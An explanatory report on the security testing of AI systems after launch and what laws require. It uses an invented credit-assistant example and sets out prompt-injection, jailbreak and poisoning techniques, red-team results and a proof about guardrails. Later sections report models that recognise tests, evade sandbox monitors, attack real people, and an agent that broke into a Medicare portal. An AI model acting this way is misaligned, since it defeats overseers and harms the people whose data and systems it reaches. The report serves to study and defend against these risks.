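# Security testing of AI systems after launch: what laws and standards require

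## What runtime security is and what "continuous" can mean

Runtime security means protecting an AI system from attack while it is in use. Developers build in protection and test it before release, but a system that passes every test at launch can be insecure a few months later. Someone may have changed the system since then, but even an unchanged system can become insecure if attackers find a method that the testers did not try.

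Many laws and standards now deal with this problem, often using words such as "continuous" or "ongoing", which can mean very different amounts of work. A company might have to keep logs, report break-ins to an authority, or pay people to attack its own system every week. Only the last of these requires anyone to look for new weaknesses before an attacker uses them.

### How a deployed system works

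Most of the systems discussed here use a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a small number of developers usually train general models and many other companies build applications on top. Some developers let anyone download the model. Others offer a hosted model, which they keep on their own servers and sell access to over the internet.

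Take an invented product, the credit assistant. A vendor sells it to banks for assessing loan applications. When a loan officer opens an application, the vendor's software sends a block of text to a hosted model that belongs to another company, and gets back a summary of the applicant's finances and a recommendation. The block contains:

- the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions ("apply the bank's lending criteria; never disclose another customer's data");
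- documents that the software has just retrieved from the bank's files, such as payslips, account statements and the lending policy;
- the loan officer's question.

The model can also use tools. It may reply with a request to look up a customer record or send an email. The software then carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

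Three companies are therefore involved in the credit assistant, and the law may treat them separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on someone else's general-purpose model, EU law can regulate both the model and the finished system. The model's developer has duties for the model, while the system's provider (here the vendor) and its deployer (the bank) each have their own duties for the system. The EU AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the example falls under the Act's stricter rules.

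The main weakness is that instructions and data reach the model in the same block of text, and nothing reliably separates the vendor's rules from a sentence in an applicant's payslip. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. What an attacker can do depends on whether they can reach the question box, the documents, the training data or the model itself.

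### Guardrails, attacks and attack testing

A *guardrail* is a rule, filter or trained refusal meant to stop the system from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) sorts guardrails by whether they sit in the training data, the model, the software that runs beside the model, or the network and servers underneath. In the credit assistant, a guardrail might be a filter that deletes any account number belonging to anyone but the applicant. Vassilev also argues that no set of guardrails can be complete.

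A *jailbreak* is user input that makes the model ignore its guardrails. For example, a loan officer who wants to see a neighbour's finances might ask the model to play a character who reads records aloud in a training exercise. Other jailbreaks put the request into Morse code or a less common language. The model can process these, but its safety training may not have covered them.

In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, so the attacker need not be a user. An applicant could add a line of white text to a PDF payslip telling the assistant to describe the income as stable and recommend approval. The loan officer would see a normal payslip and have no reason to object. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also count instructions typed by the user as prompt injection. From here on, the term refers only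 to the indirect kind.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way they chose. For example, if the vendor adapts the model to lending by training it further on past loan decisions, an insider could add a few hundred records in which one employer's name always appears with an approval. Outsiders can also poison training data, because some public training sets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an abandoned address and replace its content. In a related attack that doesn't involve training, the attacker puts a false document into the files that the system searches. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document can be enough to steer the system's answers.

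*Attack testing*, also called red teaming or adversarial testing, means trying to make a system break its rules. For the credit assistant, testers might submit 60 loan applications with hidden instructions and count how many change the recommendation.

Finding no successful attacks does not show that the risk is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5%. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for evaluating AI systems, and calculates this limit for an invented customer-service agent that pays refunds. With no successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.7%, and with none in 60, as high as 6%. These limits apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, not to methods nobody had thought of at the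 time of the test.

### Six duties behind one word

Official definitions of "continuous" are loose. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, which applies to computer security in general, defines the word as checking often enough to support decisions about risk. A yearly check therefore counts as continuous if it is frequent enough to support those decisions.

"Monitoring" is also loosely defined. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, defines it as "any type of measurement" after deployment, which covers both reading a log and running a test attack. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report's open questions include how often to monitor and which events should trigger a new evaluation.

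To compare laws, one has to split the word up. Six duties can hide behind it.

| Duty | What sets it off | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nothing in particular; it runs during use | Collect and review data from the system, without attacking it on purpose |
| Incident reporting | A harmful event, such as a leak | Tell an authority, customers or the supplier |
| Change-triggered retest | Somebody modifies the system | Test or assess the modified system |
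| Threat-triggered retest | A new attack becomes known | Test the system against it, although the system is unchanged |
| Scheduled retest | A date, such as the end of each year | Test or assess the system again |
| Continuous testing | Nothing in particular; it goes on during use | Keep attacking the system for as long as anyone uses it |

Other writers draw similar lines, though they group the duties differently. Srivastava separates calendar review, monitoring, scheduled challenge and reassessment after an event. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, matches the method to the speed of change. It proposes periodic audits for slow-moving matters, automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest, and reviews triggered by events such as training runs, releases, later rounds of training and incidents. Those examples don't include new attacks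 published by outsiders, so the table gives threats their own row.

Sources disagree about how much testing is enough. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, holds that evaluation has to run continuously, not just once before release. For Srivastava, continuous assurance means that each piece of evidence should have an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A tester repeats the work when the date arrives or a listed component changes, instead of rerunning every test all the time. This takes less work and shows a company which old results it may still rely on. But nobody has tried this proposal in practice, and it works only if the list of triggers for retesting is complete.

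### Why monitoring is not testing

Suppose the bank's security team reads the credit assistant's log for March, which covers 9,000 applications. In 14 of them, a filter blocked a document with hidden instructions. The team now knows that people are attempting prompt injection and that the filter stopped 14 attempts.

Now suppose another applicant wrote the hidden instruction in Welsh and the filter missed it. The log would show an ordinary application with a favourable recommendation. Suppose also that an instruction split across two documents would get past the filter, but no applicant has tried this yet. The log would contain no trace of this weakness, but a tester who thought of splitting the instruction could find it in an afternoon.

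So a log shows the attacks that people tried and that somebody or something noticed, but not the attacks that would succeed. Noticing attacks is itself hard. Vassilev and colleagues count detecting that a model is under attack among the field's unsolved problems, and cite a proof that spotting manipulated inputs is as difficult as classifying them correctly. A month with no recorded attacks may mean that the system is safe or that the detection does not work. Srivastava's sensible rule is to treat a lack of reports from a part of the system that nobody monitors as an open question and never as evidence of safety.

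Testing also has gaps that monitoring can help fill. Rao and colleagues point out that the controlled settings testers work in do not reproduce the variety of real use. A tester who has never met a mortgage broker, for example, may not guess what brokers put in their emails. Monitoring can reveal such things and give testers new ideas, but it cannot replace testers. A law that requires only monitoring does not require anyone to look for untried attacks before attackers do.

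### Four events after launch

The vendor tests the credit assistant thoroughly and the bank starts to use it. Then four things happen.

**Event A: the model's developer updates the model.** The vendor's software still sends text to the same address, but a different version of the model responds. *AI Assurance* gives this as a reason why a system can pass a test today and fail it tomorrow, even though nobody has changed the application's code. The update may make the assistant safer or less safe, and the vendor cannot tell which from its old test results.

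**In Event B, researchers publish a new attack.** The attack works on the credit assistant even though its model, system prompt, documents and tools have not changed. Anyone who reads the publication can copy it.

**Event C: the bank connects a new document source.** The assistant can now read a mailbox where outside brokers send supporting documents. Anyone who can write to that mailbox can add text to the model's input. The vendor tested the system without this connection and may not know about it.

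**Event D: an attack leaks customer records.** A hidden instruction in an uploaded document makes the assistant look up other customers and send their details to a web address the attacker controls. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that send out private data this way.

A change-triggered retest can catch both the new model version and the new mailbox, because each is a change to the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, fresh data and new tools among the changes that can each invalidate earlier evidence. Organisations still have to decide which changes are big enough to require a retest. Under Srivastava's default rules, a test result becomes invalid after a major change to a component it critically depends on, but after a small patch to that component, a person only has to confirm that the result still holds.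 Many small patches could therefore add up to a different system without any retest, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new certification.

The leak is what incident reporting exists for, provided that somebody notices it. By then the records are gone.

Event B shows the differences between the legal regimes most clearly. A law that requires new tests only after a change requires nothing here, because the system has not changed. Monitoring detects the attack only if someone uses it against this bank and it triggers the alarm. A scheduled retest will happen eventually, but it helps only if the testers have added the new attack to their list. If they repeat last year's tests on the unchanged system, they will get much the same results, and the certificate will not reflect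 the new attack. Only under a threat-triggered retest, or continuous testing that keeps up with published research, does someone check the credit assistant before the damage is done.

### Why product law checks before sale

Much of the law on AI systems, especially in the EU, is modelled on product safety law, which puts its main check before sale. In 2008 the EU adopted a package to improve its existing product rules, which the European Commission's *New legislative framework* page describes as strengthening the conditions for placing products on the market. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show, through a conformity assessment, that it meets the legal requirements. According to slides by DG GROW (2024), the Commission department responsible for industry, the preferred route for products of low to medium risk involves no outside body, while other products need an independent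 assessor. The manufacturer then uses the CE mark to declare that the product conforms. Authorities also check products already on the market, sometimes in a laboratory, as a backup to the checks before sale.

Testing before sale makes good sense for a kettle. Every kettle the factory makes is the same as the one tested, so one test covers them all. The dangers are heat and electricity, which do not adapt to get around safeguards. Faults are also far cheaper to fix while the manufacturer still has all the kettles than after they are sold.

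The credit assistant doesn't fit the assumptions behind compliance rules very well. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says these rules usually assume a product with stable characteristics and separate versions, which an assessor can certify at a set point and review periodically. Nannini and colleagues review work by legal scholars who find a similar problem in the EU AI Act, which assumes separate products and risks that don't change.

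Product law has tried to adapt to software. Under the Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, manufacturers are expected to "foresee the risks" of a product's software when they place the product on the market, according to the law firm Cooley's *The New Blue EU Updates Key Blue Guide to Products Laws* (2022). The Guide also has a test for when an altered product counts as a new one. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists the conditions, which include an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type, and a new hazard or a higher level of risk. The bank's new mailbox might meet both. A newly published attack also raises the risk, but it doesn't alter the product, so under the Guide the credit assistant is still the same product that passed.

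## The NIST proof about fixed guardrails

In May 2026 Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* arguing that no developer can build guardrails that withstand every later attack. If that is right, one round of testing before launch is not enough. NIST announced the paper on 9 June as a mathematical proof that supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security. According to the announcement, some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules, and an attacker only has to find it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the claim without examining the proof.

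The central theorem is mathematically sound, but the claim about attackers does not follow from it. If that claim is right, any certificate that a system resists all attacks is already false when someone signs it.

### The argument

Vassilev builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin restated the theorem in terms of computer programs, using unprovable truths of the form "no short program prints this string".

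A prompt is a string of characters. Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, so there are infinitely many possible prompts. The company running the system has a policy, Π, which forbids some of them. The set of forbidden prompts, Γ, is also infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer and keep it forbidden. For example, an attacker can add a question about the weather before a forbidden prompt and tell the system to ignore the question.

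The guardrails become a checker, C(T, p), where T is a statement and p is a proposed proof of it. The checker returns 1 only if T is true and it can verify p as a proof. One of Vassilev's examples of such a statement is that x is a prompt the policy forbids, which is exactly what a guardrail needs to know. But the proof itself uses a different statement:

> every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n

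Here x is a forbidden prompt, n is a whole number, and length is in bits. The statement means that x is hard to compress. The statement is false for a prompt that repeats "please" a million times, unless n is very small, because a one-line program prints the prompt. It is almost certainly true for a million random letters, even when n is 4 million.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or less, and each prints at most one string. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of all but finitely many of them.
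2. Now write a search program. It goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof that some x satisfies the statement. Then it prints that x and stops.
3. This program is short. Its loops and the checker have a fixed length, and the only other part is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10 million bits and n is a billion, the program has 10,000,030 bits.
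4. If the program ever stopped, it would have printed a string that supposedly no program of a billion bits or less can print. A checker that accepts only true statements cannot let this happen, so the search never ends.

So for large n, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker cannot verify it for any of them. This gives Vassilev's Theorem 2, which states that for every checker there is a truth it cannot verify. He concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

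### From complexity to security

A guardrail does not need to know how hard x is to compress. It needs to know whether the policy forbids x.

If the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so Theorem 2 applies and the checker cannot prove how complex most of them are. A filter that searches for that word still blocks all of them.

The search program in the proof has the same problem. It loops over all forbidden prompts up to a given length, which requires a way to tell them from permitted ones. A guardrail could use the same method to block them all. Vassilev could avoid this by searching every string instead, and Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would still be a theorem about complexity.

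Two other finite defences are also counterexamples to the security claim. The first has a single rule, to refuse every prompt, so no forbidden prompt gets through. The second accepts only prompts on a short approved list. In the credit assistant, a loan officer might choose from a menu of 12 questions, which would prevent jailbreaks typed into the question box. Applicants could still hide instructions in their payslips unless the list covered documents too, but an assistant that reads only documents approved word for word would be of little use.

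The security claim therefore needs an assumption that the system is useful, which the proof never states. Useful here has to mean that the guardrails let through every permitted prompt, because even the system with the approved list answers some prompts. The policy must also be one that no algorithm can apply correctly in every case, because the "bomb" filter lets through every permitted prompt and still succeeds.

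The same gap is easier to see in a follow-up inspired by Vassilev's work. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that beyond some n, no fixed formal system can prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n". Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex cases that comply. But the combined statement may be unprovable only because of the claim about complexity, and a verifier can prove that x complies without proving anything about its complexity. Hasan's own remedy attaches a proof of compliance to each output, which assumes that complex outputs can have such proofs.

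Vassilev's argument works better for his Theorem 4, that there are some truths a given AI system can never verify, because both the proof and the conclusion are about provability.

### Finite context windows

Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev rightly says that nobody has the resources to test them all. His Theorem 3 is supposed to extend the result to these systems. The proof has two cases, depending on whether programs of n bits or fewer can print every forbidden prompt.

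In case (5) they can. The statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is then false for every forbidden x, so the checker never verifies it, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. This is a mistake because the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and case (5) provides only false statements, which the checker correctly rejects.

In case (6), short programs cannot print all the forbidden prompts, and the earlier argument applies again. That argument works only if n is larger than the length of the search program, which includes the checker. But n cannot be much larger than the length of the longest prompt, because a program can print any prompt by containing a copy of it.

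This matters for large guardrails. In a window of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read, the longest prompt has about 32 million bits at Vassilev's average of four characters per token. A small proof checker has fewer bits than that, so the argument can work. But a guardrail that is itself a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits. Unless a far shorter program can reproduce it, any n large enough for the argument falls under case (5), and the proof establishes nothing about that guardrail.

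### What other theorems establish

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Vassilev's proof. Two papers from November 2026 reach firmer conclusions by a different method.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies a guard that reads each output of a model and either blocks it or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output is forbidden. The main idea is that a perfect guard is itself such an algorithm. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be corrected with a list of exceptions, which would make the guard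 perfect.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's records is not. A program might delete the records only after finishing some calculation, and no algorithm can tell for every calculation whether it will finish. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Someone watching the program could catch it breaking the rule, but could not conclude, however long they watched, that it never would.

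A perfect guard can still exist in principle under these theorems if outputs have a maximum length. The forbidden outputs then form a finite set, which a huge lookup table could list in full. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can produce the correct table for every maximum length.

Mistakes can also be rare. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and refuses permitted ones as rarely as desired. This guard passes a finite list of common, permitted outputs and blocks the rest, but someone has to draw up the list. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. This finding offers little reassurance about security, because attackers build such cases.

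Defenders can sometimes avoid judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly if it observes every action and can stop each one. For example, the software that sends the credit assistant's emails could refuse every address outside the bank, whatever instructions a payslip contained.

Even where a perfect guard exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) includes a theorem about a model that shares a secret key with an attacker. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, no reasonably fast filter can tell that attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Such collusion may be uncommon, according to the paper. Its main theorem doesn't require collusion, but it needs a stronger cryptographic assumption.

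The proof shows at most that if a system handles text of any kind and length, must let through everything its policy permits, and has a policy that no algorithm can decide, then no fixed set of guardrails enforces that policy perfectly. This refutes a vendor's promise of perfect guardrails for every policy. Only experiments can show whether a particular product has a weakness, or how long an attacker would need to find one.

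Amer and colleagues also point out that no output filter can exactly meet a requirement that a system "never" produce something if the requirement defines that thing by its meaning or effect. They recommend that rule drafters instead state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker.

### Finding and repairing attacks over time

Vassilev's theorems are about guardrails that stay the same. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask what happens when a defender keeps finding attacks and repairing the system. Their model proceeds in rounds and makes three assumptions:

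- In each round, the defender has at least a probability ε of discovering any given attack that still works.
- The defender repairs every discovered weakness before the next round.
- No later update undoes an earlier repair.

Suppose the attack surface, meaning all the attacks the system is exposed to, contains N attacks. The chance that any of them still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. This bound falls towards zero as t grows, so the defender eventually stops them all with probability 1.

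Working through every attack can take a very long time. Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who tries one of the N attacks at random each round, and calculate that trying all of them takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds on average. With 10,000 attacks and one round a day, that is 97,876 days, or about 268 years. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average drops to 519 days. Repairing underlying weaknesses is therefore much faster than blocking one prompt at a time.

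The assumptions are hard to meet. The first fails if testers never think of some type of attack. The third can fail because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack as a permanent test and running all of these tests after each update, along with harmless prompts that the system must still accept, so that a system that blocks everything doesn't pass.

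The finite result also limits what Theorem 3 can mean. Once the defender has repaired everything, the defence is fixed and finite, and it stops every attack on the list. Majumdar and Chavan note that this cannot happen if every allowed defence misses some attack on that list. They accept Vassilev's result and avoid a contradiction by specifying which attacks and defences each theorem covers.

If the attack surface keeps growing, however, for instance because developers lengthen the context window, there is never a day when the defender can safely stop testing. Suppose the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the defender covers one more each day. Attack 500 stops working for good on day 500, but attack 501 still works that day. The defender eventually covers each attack, but on any given day some attack still works, and a persistent attacker can keep looking for it.

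### Vassilev's advice and its legal status

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on his proof. According to NIST's announcement, he recommends that red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating the guardrails against the ones they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The phrase "continuous-monitor-and-update" leaves out the red teams' attack testing. For the credit assistant, limiting the damage might mean capping the number of customer records it can look up in an hour.

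None of this makes a system unbreakable. The goal, Vassilev told NIST, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He thinks this is possible partly because the proof shows that some prompts can get past fixed guardrails, but not how to find them.

Majumdar and Chavan turn a similar idea into a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds weaknesses, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend searching. The best choice is to spend none when

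m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time an exploit keeps working, r is how productive the search is, and c is the cost of each unit of effort. In their illustrative example the right-hand side is 4. A defender with both rates at 1 suffers a break-in half the time, and doubling both rates deters the attacker completely. Since the two rates multiply, faster recovery can make up for slower testing.

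That trade works less well for the credit assistant. The model measures harm by how long a break-in lasts, but an attacker can copy customer records in seconds, and repairing the system doesn't get them back. Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. In the model, the defender compares the cost of protection with its own losses, so a vendor that bears little of its customers' losses will buy less protection.

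Neither the paper nor the announcement creates a legal duty to follow this advice. NIST's catalogue lists Vassilev's paper as a journal article, not as one of the agency's standards or frameworks. A duty to keep testing the credit assistant would have to come from a law, a regulator or a contract.

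## What attacks and incidents after launch have shown

Even if Vassilev is right that every fixed set of guardrails has gaps, a gap that takes attackers ten years to find would hardly matter to a bank. Experiments can show how soon attackers find real gaps. They also show that a passed test can mislead, either because attackers have learned something new since the test or because the test was too weak from the start.

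### Retesting published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

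The two tests used the same defences but different attackers. Inventors usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program that isn't tailored to how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which adjust each attempt based on how the defence responded to the last one. Some were automated programs, and others were people, including more than 500 who joined an online contest.

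Two of the defences would be easy to add to the credit assistant. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted document. On a standard set of test attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but an adaptive search program raised them above 95% for both defences. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

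These figures don't show how long a defence would last in real use. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not what resources that would take, so they assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and chose the method they expected to work best. They also tested each defence separately, while a careful company might combine several. The models they used are now out of date, and nobody appears to have retested these 12 defences on current ones.

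Two honest testers could examine the same defence and report success rates of 1% and 95%. Either report would satisfy a law that only requires a company to test its product before launch.

### A month of attacks for prize money

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prize money by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the agent had access to medical records and the attacker tried to see another patient's file.

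The participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers produced every type of forbidden behaviour on the organisers' list.

About one attempt in 29 succeeded. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, a tester who makes 25 of them has about a 42% chance of seeing none succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and skilled attackers succeed more often than average, but the calculation shows how a product could pass a small test and then fail within a month when many people attack it.

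Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. If the credit assistant is similar, its vendor should worry more about attacks in applicants' documents than in the loan officer's questions.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one attempt at each, and most models failed on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are higher than for new attacks because the researchers had picked attacks known to work, an advantage that a criminal who copies a published attack also has.

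Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on the others. An attack that researchers publish against an unrelated product might therefore work on the credit assistant the same day. The vendor also can't rely on buying a more capable model, because in the contest, capability had little connection to resistance to attack.

### A prompt injection in a product on sale

The contest used simulated tools, but the same weakness has turned up in a real product. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, had been on sale to large companies since November 2023. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak. An outsider could make Copilot send them internal data by sending an employee a single email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May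 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying it had affected no customers.

For about four months, Microsoft knew of a working attack on a product in daily use. Aim Security found the flaw by attacking the product. Monitoring could not have revealed the flaw if no attacker had used it.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once. The credit assistant's vendor could do the same for its own software, but it would have to wait for the model's developer to fix a weakness in the hosted model.

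### The effort needed to break safeguards

Some safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests. For biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as long on the newer system. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. But AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

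*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the improvement to targeted investment rather than more capable models. For example, companies added separate programs that flag harmful conversations, or trained their models further to resist attack. Protection therefore varies by company, by kind of request, and by the kind of access an attacker has. If a bank's credit assistant runs on a model that now resists questions about pathogens, the bank cannot conclude that the assistant also resists instructions hidden in payslips.

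In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The December figures measured how long human experts needed to do this. Once a program can do the work, the risk depends on how much it costs to run and who has a copy. Anyone who had based a safety claim on those figures would have needed to check it again two months later, even if their system had not changed. This is Event B from the credit assistant's story.

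### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-launch tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that the suspicion had affected a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious omission, because nobody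 can correct the test results without that estimate.

Other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This suggests that a test can make a model look better than it is, but it was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

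Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect explanations moving the score in opposite directions.

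The same problem could easily affect attack testing, though neither experiment measured resistance to outside attackers. Suppose testers invent a loan applicant with a suspiciously round salary and hide an instruction in the payslip. The model may detect the test and refuse the instruction, so the credit assistant passes. If a real applicant's payslip contained the same instruction with no sign of a test, the model might follow it.

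Testing again after launch does not solve this. If the testers use the same sort of invented applicant a year later, the model can detect the test just as easily, and a law that requires yearly retests would produce more results with the same error.

Guardrails outside the model, such as a block on emails to addresses outside the bank, work the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. Testers can also use more realistic material, which should make a test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, proposes taking conversations from a recent release, removing identifying details, and seeing how the new model responds. But old conversations contain only the attacks people have already tried.

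Monitoring real use avoids invented material, but it is also getting harder. Companies now often use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

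In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a bank that relies on monitoring alone would also need to test the monitor, and retest it when the model changes.

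A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It found similar results in other companies' models. Testing an agent with internet access can therefore cause the kind of incident the test is meant to prevent.

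### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. No customer was using the agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, without an account or password.

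The model read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, other personal information or login details. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the model reached four Australian government systems.

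The table gives dates in Australian time. In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened, so many reports use that date.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal, and nobody raises an alarm | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
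| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
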